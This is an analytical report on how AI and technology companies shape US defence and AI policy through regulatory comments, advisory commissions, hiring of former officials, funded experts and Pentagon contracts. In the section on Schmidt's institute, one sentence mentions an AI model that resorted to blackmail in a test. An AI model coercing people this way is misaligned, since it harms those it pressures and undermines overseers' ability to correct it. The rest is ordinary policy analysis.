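Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the case for less regulation depends on three assumptions: that a technical lead lasts, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that moving faster makes a country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the top American models in some areas at a fraction of the price, which is further evidence that leads are short.

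Even a short lead can be useful. Project Glasswing's partners found their 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Abiri's case against the second assumption is weaker, because much of the research on how rules affect innovation deals with environmental regulation. Whether the third assumption holds depends on the rule. A 30-day test would use up part of a lead measured in months, but it could also reveal that a model would help China's hackers as much as American defenders. The companies' general appeals to the race don't help officials weigh the delay against what the test might reveal.

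### Whether comments change rules

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. The law exempts military and foreign affairs functions and most export controls, so Lutnick could restrict Fable without inviting comments. Officials also did not have to respond to the comments they received on the Action Plan, because it was not a binding rule.

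Even where the duty applies, researchers disagree about how much influence comments have. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews their work. Studies from 1998 and 2002 found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. Later research with more data, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have more influence than other groups. In 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often discuss a comment to protect the rule in court while keeping their own policy, so a company named in a rule's explanation may not have influenced the rule.

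To study what information commenters give agencies, Tran and colleagues collected 40 dockets (the public files on proposed rules or requests for information) from ten federal agencies. After removing short, duplicate and unreadable submissions, they had 2,664 comments related to AI. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand.

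Businesses cited sources less often than most other organisations, and only individuals cited them less. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. Civil-society groups cited 2.3 times as much as businesses, and trade associations 1.7 times as much. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, which suggests that some companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

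These results count against one theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how comments affected regulators, so the results don't show that business comments have little effect. The researchers cite a survey of 115 former environmental regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A company can provide both without citing anyone. Officials might learn more from a letter from Anthropic about what Mythos did in the company's own tests than from any other comment in the docket, even if the letter contained no citations.

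## Advisory bodies: from recommendation to law

An executive who sits on a government advisory body is better placed to influence policy than a company that submits a comment, which officials can leave unanswered. The government has asked for the body's advice, and the executive helps write it. The body issues that advice in the name of all its members, which makes it harder to tell who proposed a recommendation.

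### The rules for advisory committees

Congress, the president and department heads can all create advisory committees, and whoever creates one normally decides who picks its members. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees that advise the executive branch and have at least one member from outside the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Each committee must file a charter that defines its task, and it must announce its meetings and hold them in public, with exceptions for matters such as classified information.

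The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. The Act does not limit how many seats an industry may hold, and agencies check the balance in different ways. Four executives from rival chip firms might disagree about exports but all want the Pentagon to buy more chips. Whether the Act lets private citizens sue over a breach is an open question, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure.

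The Act has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own. Members who serve as "special government employees", outsiders who work for the government temporarily or part time, are subject to a criminal statute, section 208. They disclose their finances, usually on a confidential form, and must stay out of official matters that affect those finances unless they get a waiver. Section 208 does not cover members whom an agency appoints as "representatives" to speak for an industry, a union or another group. According to GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a 2004 audit for Congress, some agencies had appointed experts as representatives of their field, so those experts were not reviewed for conflicts of interest.

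Section 208 also does not cover broad policy. An Amazon executive on a committee could not advise on whether Amazon should win a particular contract, but could probably recommend that the whole Pentagon move to commercial cloud computing.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

In the defence authorization act for 2019, Congress created a commission to recommend how the United States could use AI for defence and stay ahead of its rivals. The commission has left the fullest record of any advisory body on AI and security. Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one, according to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (Simonite, 2021).

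Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission and was still on the board of Google's parent company when the work began. The other commissioners included Andrew Moore of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. A third of the commissioners had ties to these four companies, which all sold cloud computing and wanted the Pentagon's business. OpenAI had no seat and Anthropic did not yet exist, so the case shows what established technology companies could do through an advisory body.

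The commission delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021. It wanted the armed forces ready to use AI by 2025 and federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. It also wanted the intelligence agencies to automate many tasks fully by 2030 and a new academy to train technical staff for the government, VentureBeat reported. The commission accepted fully autonomous weapons if commanders authorised their use and the weapons complied with international law.

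The AI Commission also recommended safeguards, such as risk assessments for AI systems that the government uses. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) that the commission proposed no substantive limits for Congress to enact.

The final version was supposed to represent a consensus, but VentureBeat noted that Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters, one on the foundations of future defence and the other on speeding up AI innovation. Both chapters called for large investments in computing, which Google and Microsoft sell.

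### How many recommendations the government adopted

The commission sent Congress proposals in batches before its final report, and later attached draft bills and executive orders so that lawmakers and the White House could copy the wording. By the commission's own count, the defence authorization act for 2021 included 19 of its recommendations. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) cites the commission's former spokesperson for the same number, while Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, gives "over 19". Nobody seems to have published an independent count.

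It is hard to calculate a success rate from this number. One batch in 2020 contained 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*, and the commission had sent another batch earlier that year. The act therefore contained fewer than 54 per cent of the proposals made by then. But many of those proposals needed only a department's order, not legislation, and Congress passed the act before the final report came out.

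The count of executive actions is even weaker evidence of the commission's influence. The former spokesperson told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had told Congress it planned such a bureau in June 2019, before the commission had recommended anything. The commission may have helped revive a stalled plan, but it did not originate the plan.

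In the defence act for 2022, Congress later required the Pentagon to report on the commission's recommendations, including its activities in response and the funding for each, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. Such a report would be a sounder basis for a count than the commission's own list, because it would cover what happened after a provision became law.

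Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the same 2019 act to advise on cybersecurity, and the commission's successor project grades its original 82 recommendations every year. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) found that the government had fully implemented about 35 per cent of them (about 29), down from 48 per cent (about 39) a year earlier. The project is grading its own predecessor's recommendations, but it is unlikely to have invented a decline. A government can adopt a recommendation and later cut the staff or money that made it work, and counting clauses in a statute would not reveal those cuts.

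### Two recommendations from draft to statute

The AI commission's *First Quarter Recommendations*, from the spring of 2020, included two proposals about who should be in charge of AI at the Pentagon. The table shows how the 2021 act took them up.

| Stage | A steering committee on new technology | The Joint AI Center |
|---|---|---|
| Before | No such committee | Its director reported to the Pentagon's chief information officer |
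| The commission's proposal | Defence and intelligence leaders would chair it together | The director should answer to the top of the department |
| The 2021 act | Allowed a committee of Pentagon leaders, without the intelligence co-chair | The director reports to the deputy secretary of defence |
| Later | The authority expired in October 2024 | The Pentagon merged the centre into a new AI office in 2022 and put that office under an undersecretary in 2025 |

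Both proposals count as adopted, although Congress changed the first and neither arrangement is still in force. The commission fairly clearly influenced the statute, since its proposals came first and senators who wanted to act on its early work introduced a bill that summer.

It is much harder to say whether the commissioners from industry had any part in the steering committee's creation. The committee looks like a government idea. Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair, had been deputy secretary of defence and would have known how easily new technology stalls when it has to pass between offices. A committee of officials also gave Google and Amazon no sales opportunity.

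The companies had more to gain from a stronger Joint AI Center, which was supposed to spread AI through the armed forces with help from commercial suppliers, including Google. But the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had already told Congress in a December 2019 study that the centre lacked the authority to do its job.

Officials could also bring their own ideas into the commission. Agencies lent it civilian and military staff, and congressional aides worked closely with it, according to the executive director's letter in NSCAI's *Final Report*. An official whose superiors had rejected a proposal could try again through the commission, which might send it back to the department under Schmidt's name. That would be influence by the commission but not by the companies represented on it.

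Congress also adopted a recommendation that directly suited the companies, to bring more of their AI staff into the Pentagon through an existing exchange programme. Simonite reports another such recommendation, for an internal Pentagon platform that would buy computing from "a pool of vetted cloud companies". Four of the companies most likely to join that pool had people on the commission, which gave them an obvious motive to recommend the platform. However, the Pentagon had been trying to buy commercial cloud computing since before the commission existed.

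The commission approved the two proposals in the table while it was still meeting in private, before a lawsuit forced it to open its meetings to the public. Minutes of the early meetings might show who proposed what.

### The lawsuit and Schmidt's investments

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in September 2019 to get the commission's records. The government argued that the commission was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but in December a federal judge ruled that it was. In June 2020 he ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act also applied, so the commission had to open its meetings.

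By March 2021, NSCAI had held five public sessions, totaling about 15 hours, and released more than 2,500 pages. The commissioners describe this as a commitment to transparency in the preface to their *Final Report*. They also posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment, which is more than most committees do. But the public sessions came after the judge's ruling, when the commission had already been working for more than a year.

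The released emails are of limited use because officials blacked out much of the text, citing personal privacy and internal deliberations. One legible message, published by EPIC (2020), is about a request to extend the commission's life. The writer called the request "pro forma", or routine, and wanted it in the chairman's mark, the version of the defence bill that a committee chairman puts forward for amendment. The commission got its extension. It evidently knew this shortcut, which lobbyists also use.

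Schmidt's finances attracted the most criticism. He filed a 38-page disclosure, far longer than those of the other commissioners, and the government withheld all of it, according to EPIC. CNBC (2022) found in investment records that he invested directly in a handful of AI start-ups while he was chairman, beginning with one in freight logistics. He had also invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor. Walter Shaub, a former head of the government's ethics office, told CNBC that this was "absolutely a conflict of interest".

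The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, complained that in September 2019 an employee of Schmidt's private fund asked the commission's staff to suggest people in Chinese AI whom Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity". The group also pointed to a report that one of his foundations held shares in the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba while he was warning Congress about Chinese leadership in technology.

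CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rule. His spokesperson told Simonite that Schmidt was appointed for his expertise and that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed his ethics forms. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, answered the wider charge of industry bias by saying that most commissioners came from outside the industry and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. Horvitz called his fellow commissioners "deeply committed to the mission".

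Schmidt and his critics can both be right about the law. More federal spending on AI would help nearly everyone who invests in it, which is too general a benefit for section 208 to cover, but Schmidt's investments still gave him a private reason to recommend it. They probably did not change his mind, because he had been telling the Pentagon to buy more commercial technology since at least 2016. The stronger criticism came from Ben Winters of EPIC, who observed that the commission had recommended neither comprehensive privacy legislation nor any concrete rights for people whom AI harms. A chairman with no stake in the industry, or a few more commissioners from outside it, might have asked for them.

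### The Defense Innovation Board

Schmidt learned this work at the Defense Innovation Board, which Defense Secretary Ash Carter created in 2016 to bring in ideas from Silicon Valley. Schmidt chaired the board until 2020, and its members included people from Google and Facebook.

In 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board for ethical principles on military AI. The board proposed five in October 2019, and the Pentagon adopted all five in February 2020 with some changes in wording. For example, the board had wanted the Pentagon to "avoid" unintended bias in AI systems, and the Pentagon promised to "minimize" it. The board shaped the text, but Pentagon officials decided what to promise.

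The other result, a separate and faster track for buying software, was worth more to suppliers. Congress had told the board to study how the Pentagon buys software, and the board recommended the track in 2019. Congress ordered one in the next defence act, and Hegseth made it the preferred route for software in 2025. The law followed the recommendation and closely resembles it, so this is one of the better examples of an advisory body's influence. But Congress had asked for a solution, so it was already looking for something to enact.

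In February 2021 the new defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed the board's members and those of most other Pentagon advisory boards while he reviewed the boards.

### The Homeland Security board of 2024

The Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an AI safety and security board in April 2024, on the orders of President Joe Biden. The members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with civil-rights leaders, academics and elected officials.

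In November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on how AI developers, cloud providers and the operators of power grids and other vital services should share responsibility for safety. Trump took office two months later and revoked the executive order behind the board, and his officials dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees.

There is no evidence that the framework changed a binding rule, and it had little time to do so. Companies may still follow some of its advice, but most of the developers on the board already had their own safety policies. Serving alongside the secretary gave members little influence once the secretary had left.

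### The president's science council

Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in January 2025, with room for 24 members, but named none for more than a year. In February 2026 Foushee (2026) and other members of Congress wrote to the White House asking for transparency about the council. Trump named the first 13 members in March. FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* lists them, including Zuckerberg, Huang, Su of AMD, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison and Catz of Oracle, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Only one of the 13, the physicist John Martinis, works at a university.

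Under Biden, 20 of the council's 30 members belonged to the national academies of science, engineering and medicine, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the chemistry magazine C&EN that nearly every new member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council would advise on.

Sacks, who now co-chairs the council, received ethics waivers when he was Trump's AI adviser. He sold some holdings, including Amazon and Meta shares, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, called the waivers a "sham". Sacks has denied wrongdoing. A waiver permits a declared conflict of interest, so the dispute is about how carefully the White House weighed the public interest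 before signing.

The council cannot make decisions, but the risk report that the AI task force commissioned from it matters to every developer. Gold reported that it is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The March list includes someone from Meta and someone from Google, but no one from OpenAI or Anthropic, which both had seats on the Homeland Security board. Unless the White House has since added them, Meta and Google will help write advice on how the government should hold all developers to account, while their competitors will have to submit comments.

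Whether this helps Meta and Google depends on the report. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the council may have little room to recommend any. Zuckerberg also had a faster route, as the September accord showed, and the council is probably a second chance for him to say the same thing.

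### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its Reserve and put them in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. Three more joined in June 2026, one from the internet company Cloudflare, one from the venture capital firm Sutter Hill and one formerly at Reddit. The officers advise senior Army leaders part time and keep their civilian careers, according to MeriTalk's *Army Commissions 3 More Tech Executives Into Executive Innovation Corps*.

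Army officials say the first group advised on data about munitions supply, investment in the Army's own arms plants, autonomous systems and defences against drones. These topics are closer to purchases than anything the science council has discussed. Palantir, for example, sells software that analyses supply chains, and Meta has worked with Anduril on headsets for soldiers. The Army said at the start that the officers would stay out of projects that could benefit their employers, but that rule is hard to apply to general advice. Stan (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* that ethics watchdogs were asking questions about the second group too.

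About seven weeks after Sankar became an officer, the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Nobody has shown that Sankar had anything to do with the agreement, and the timing is weak evidence that he did. The agreement combined 75 existing contracts, Palantir had been selling to the Army for more than a decade, and an arrangement of that size takes months to prepare.

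The executives in Detachment 201 advise as individual officers, so they hold no public meetings and publish no recommendations. Outsiders can trace the AI commission's proposals clause by clause into a statute, but they have no published advice from the detachment to compare with anything the Army later bought.

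## Go-betweens: former officials, policy institutes and funded experts

Dan Driscoll was secretary of the Army when it commissioned the executives of Detachment 201, one of whom worked at OpenAI. He resigned in September 2026 after clashes with Hegseth, and OpenAI hired him two months later. A former official can tell a company how the Pentagon makes decisions and who makes them. A policy institute can bring an idea to officials who would distrust it from a supplier. Reporters can easily find both kinds of connection and often treat them as proof that a company got what it wanted.

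### Who has moved

These are some of the former officials who now work for OpenAI and Anthropic or sit on their boards:

| Person | In government | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI, senior counselor for national security modernization |
| Dean Ball | AI adviser in the White House science office under Trump | OpenAI, head of a new team on AI policy and internal governance |
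| Thomas Lind | Head of policy for the national cyber director | OpenAI |
| Sasha Baker | Defense Department and National Security Council under Biden | OpenAI, national security policy |
| Katrina Mulligan | Senior Pentagon official for special operations | OpenAI, head of national security partnerships with the government |
| Paul Christiano | Senior official at the government's AI testing institute | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |
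| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council under Biden | Anthropic |

Anthropic has also hired Sihao Huang, another former official. Lind was still planning his departure in June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Ball said he was joining OpenAI to help shape "a new kind of institution", according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it did not expect to agree with him on everything.

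Fewer people have gone the other way, from AI companies into government. *Pete Hegseth's Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive* describes the Pentagon's AI leaders, including Emil Michael, formerly of Uber, and Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary and co-founder of the private equity firm Cerberus. Neither came from a frontier AI company. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose a former Anthropic researcher to run CAISI, its model-testing office, but then gave the job to Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, though Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is the obvious explanation.

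The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, counted 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 22 of them at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta, and calls such hiring a tool for getting lax rules and lucrative contracts. The count leaves out Driscoll and everyone else from Trump's administrations, and it doesn't show how many Biden officials went to banks or universities instead. Some of the jobs, such as managing a child-safety project at Meta, have little to do with national security.

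### Cooling-off rules

Federal law lets a former official work for an AI company but restricts what he or she may do there. Four rules matter most for people who leave the Pentagon:

| Rule | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Contact ban | For a year, a former senior official may not try to influence the old department on someone else's behalf. For a specific contract the official worked on, the ban is permanent | Talking to Congress |
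| Lobbying ban from the defence act for 2018 | For one or two years, former generals, admirals and civilians of similar rank may not lobby the executive branch on defence, or help others prepare to | Lobbying Congress, and general advice to an employer |
| Pay ban | For a year, an official who had a leading role in a contract worth over $10 million may not take pay from that contractor | Working for a division that makes different products |
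| Ethics opinion | For two years, certain former officials may not take a contractor's pay without first getting a written opinion on which rules apply | Taking the job once the opinion has arrived |

The contact ban probably applies to Driscoll until September 2027. OpenAI announced that he would focus on American allies and help its teams understand what security institutions need, and the ban permits most of that work. For example, he can explain to a colleague how the Army plans its software purchases, as long as he isn't preparing that colleague for a particular lobbying meeting. An outsider would find it very hard to check which he was doing.

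Enforcement depends heavily on the companies and the former officials. Contractors must declare in their bids that their employees comply with several of the older rules. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), an audit for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not considered adding the newer lobbying ban to that declaration, and the Pentagon agreed to look into doing so. No rule required contractors to keep a list of the former officials they employed.

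Consultants are even harder to track. The Daily Beast reported that Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, works with Anthropic. Fields said he was not on Anthropic's staff and did not lobby for the company. If so, lobbying reports would not show what he does for it.

### Conflicts of interest in office

Section 208, which keeps many advisory committee members out of matters affecting their own finances, also applies to people who enter government from business. The law counts the holdings of a spouse or minor child, but not those of an adult child. It also counts the interests of a company with which the official is negotiating for a job. An official who wants to work on a matter that affects an investment has to sell the investment or get a waiver.

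A separate rule generally bars new officials for a year from specific matters involving a recent employer, though an ethics official can make an exception. The rule would probably have been an immediate problem for the Anthropic researcher, because CAISI tests Anthropic's models.

Officials who must sell an investment can request a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into assets such as government bonds or a broad fund. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports that Michael obtained one for his shares in xAI four days before the Pentagon announced a deal with the company. He sold the shares on January 9, 2026, for between $5 million and $25 million. His return was between 400 and 4,800 per cent; the range is wide because officials report values only in broad brackets. The Pentagon said he had followed the rules.

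He may well have followed the law, since section 208 allows an official to keep an investment while his department deals with the company, as long as he stays out of the matter. The sale figures don't show whether he stayed out. But he still owned part of a supplier when the Pentagon announced the deal, and a rule requiring officials to sell such investments before taking office would have prevented that.

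In March 2026 Jacobin published *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026), an investigation by the news site the Lever. The Lever said that Michael had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor of Anthropic while he was helping to exclude Anthropic from Pentagon work. If the competitor was xAI, he had sold those shares before the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the accusation would rest on his conduct before January 9 or on other investments.

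Despite his background, Michael promised in an interview to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that refuse to cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

### What the connections are worth

The best count of former defence officials at contractors covers the years before frontier AI companies sold much to the Pentagon. GAO matched personnel records with tax data for people who left the Defense Department from 2014 to 2019, and looked for them at 14 large contractors:

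| Group | Left the department, 2014–2019 | Worked for the 14 contractors in 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior and acquisition officials | 100,660 | 1,718 | 1.7% |
| Everyone else | 1,397,222 | 35,314 | 2.5% |

*1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021) gives a total of 1,718 former officials. Only 102 were generals, admirals or senior civilians, and the other 1,616 were acquisition officials, such as programme managers and contracting officers. Taken together, these senior and acquisition officials were less likely than other leavers to work for one of the contractors, which shows that the figure of 1,700, often quoted by critics, means little without the number who went elsewhere. Their hiring could still be harmful, because one general who knows the budget may be worth more to a contractor than 100 mechanics.

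An earlier GAO audit, from 2008, came closer to measuring the risk. It found 2,435 such former officials at 52 contractors. From a sample, it estimated that at least 422 could have been working on contracts connected with their old agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had handled in government. Those nine may have done nothing improper, but an investigator should look at their cases first.

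The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) tried to measure what connections are worth by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 per cent on average. The senator's departure didn't make the lobbyist less skilled or knowledgeable, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

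Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser (2014) studied share prices and senior Pentagon appointments under six presidents. A company's shares tended to rise when one of its people got such a post, and also when it hired a former official. Close competitors' shares did not react to the appointments. Investors expected some benefit, but share prices can't show whether the benefit was inside knowledge, easier access or a changed decision.

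Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So (2013) came closest to measuring actual results. They examined federal contracts after Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994. Companies with former Republican politicians and officials on their boards gained contracts, and those with Democratic ones lost them. The companies had chosen these directors before the election, so they couldn't have hired them in response to it. However, the new majority may also have favoured products that the companies with Republican directors happened to make.

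These results make it reasonable to expect that Driscoll is worth something to OpenAI, but they don't show that he has changed any decision. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that, as secretary, Driscoll pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of having its own written. Such a policy helps OpenAI, which may have hired him because he already believed in it. The date on which he and OpenAI first discussed a job would help show whether he was thinking of his next job when he set the policy, but it isn't public.

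Mulligan's case is more promising as evidence of influence, because The Information's *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* links her to a particular decision, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A researcher would still have to compare her role with what the Pentagon wanted anyway. Liddell's case shows how little a well-connected appointee can achieve. He joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, after months of friction between the company and the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk the next month.

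### Schmidt's institute

A donor who wants to affect security policy can pay for an institute that writes reports, brings officials and suppliers together and employs experts who may later join the government. When Eric Schmidt's public commission closed in 2021, he co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, runs the project.

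The institute holds an AI exhibition in Washington. In June 2025, senior officers there discussed Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian air bases, procurement experts talked about buying AI faster, and OpenAI promoted a model it had installed at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon sponsored a gala that week, where the commerce secretary gave the main speech. *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune reporter's first-hand account of both events, describes them as a "parallel AI universe" in which winning the race against China came first and nobody mentioned copyright or a model that had resorted to blackmail in a test.

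The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that same week that AI companies were trying to reduce their business risks through subsidies and steady public contracts, often from the military or prisons. An exhibition where suppliers meet procurement officials fits that argument. But most of the officials there already wanted to buy AI, so their attendance doesn't show that Schmidt's institute persuaded them. The institute may have introduced sellers to buyers, which is more useful to a small company than to OpenAI.

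Schmidt's money is also separate from Google's. He no longer runs Google, and he has his own investments and long-held views on defence. If the institute recommends more spending on military drones, the recommendation may reflect his wishes alone.

### Donors who fear AI, and the experts they pay for

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million, nearly all its funding, from the foundation Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The foundation, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long paid for work on catastrophic risks from AI. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in March 2021. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan, also from CSET, who became one of the main designers of the controls on chip exports to China.

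Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later supported those controls. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes these connections using government records.

Buchanan came to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and other non-profit bodies. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers covered his time there, although Open Philanthropy had funded the centre where he became known. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that large AI companies were using such appointments to influence policy "from the inside" for the benefit of the experts' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden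 and senior White House staff, and that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts.

The dates weaken the idea that Anthropic was behind this. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. The request the Examiner cites is a 2025 letter asking Trump to keep controls that Biden's officials had already written. No published record shows that Anthropic asked Buchanan for them beforehand. The evidence fits the simpler explanation that Moskovitz gave money to several people who worried about AI and agreed on much.

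Donors can also pay for staff directly. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places them in congressional offices and federal agencies. The offices get experts without paying their salaries. Critics said that the fellows drew attention away from present harms and towards distant catastrophes, and that strict licensing would favour the leading developers. Horizon says that its funders do not choose the fellows or decide where they work.

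Horizon has answered the charge that a donor gives the fellows orders, but a donor may have influence without giving any. A senator's office may want an expert on military AI and have no money for one. If the available fellows come mostly from a programme whose founders and funders worry about AI catastrophe, the senator will probably hear about that risk first, even if every fellow gives honest advice. To test whether this affected legislation, a researcher could compare an office's bills before and after a fellow arrived, and compare them with the bills of similar offices that had no fellow.

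Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally. But if Anthropic's shares rise, the charity will have more money to give away, possibly to institutes that advise the government on the AI industry.

Experts hired by one administration may not stay under the next. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) reported that Biden's officials recruited more than 200 AI experts and that most were gone by April 2025.

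### Hiring for protection

Some of these hires seem meant more to protect the companies from foreign spies, and from the government itself, than to influence the government. OpenAI made an FBI veteran its head of corporate security in 2025 and has recruited from the CIA. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Counting these hires as lobbyists would exaggerate the companies' political effort. Other appointments serve both purposes. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, can advise OpenAI's board on espionage and also knows most of the people who run American intelligence.

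Timing can help separate the two motives. A company that wants to shape a government decision is likely to hire before the decision, while one that wants protection is likely to hire after it gets into trouble. OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, a job advertisement for its Washington office, says the company created the post in response to government actions. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* reported that Anthropic appointed its first head of global affairs after the Pentagon dispute and the export controls on Fable.

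Democrats' gains have led technology companies to take similar precautions. OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer, to lead government outreach. Other companies made comparable moves as a Democratic House, which could investigate them, became more likely, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks*.

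Such hires can also backfire. Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers, which irritated Trump officials who worked on AI, two people told The Information. The company then planned to hire a Republican for a government relations job, but instead promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

Self-protection explains Anthropic's hires in 2026 better than an attempt to buy control of policy does, but a company often has to influence government to protect itself. Anthropic is still fighting the supply-chain-risk designation in court. If a former official persuaded the Pentagon to withdraw it, that would protect the company by changing a government decision.

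## Contracts: how a supplier comes to advise its customer

A company that already sells to the Pentagon can reach officials without hiring one of their former colleagues. Its staff meet officials to deliver the product, and the contract may require them to give advice. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements of this kind with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These were "other transaction" agreements, which leave most terms to negotiation and keep much of what is agreed out of public databases.

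### How an other transaction agreement works

The rules that these agreements mostly escape are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on competition, prices and accounting. An agreement for a prototype usually goes through four stages:

1. An office describes a problem, and companies propose ways to solve it.
2. The office picks one or more companies and negotiates terms with each, including payment and who will own the software.
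3. The company builds and tests the prototype, and the two sides amend the agreement as they learn what works.
4. If the prototype succeeds and the office chose the company competitively, it can order production without a new competition.

Congress began other transaction agreements as a pilot programme in 1989 to attract partners, such as universities, that did not normally work for the military. An agreement must usually give a significant role to a "nontraditional" contractor, but the definition is so broad that the big arms makers often qualify. Toh and Ayoub report that most of the money has gone to these big companies. According to government auditors' figures they cite, spending on the agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

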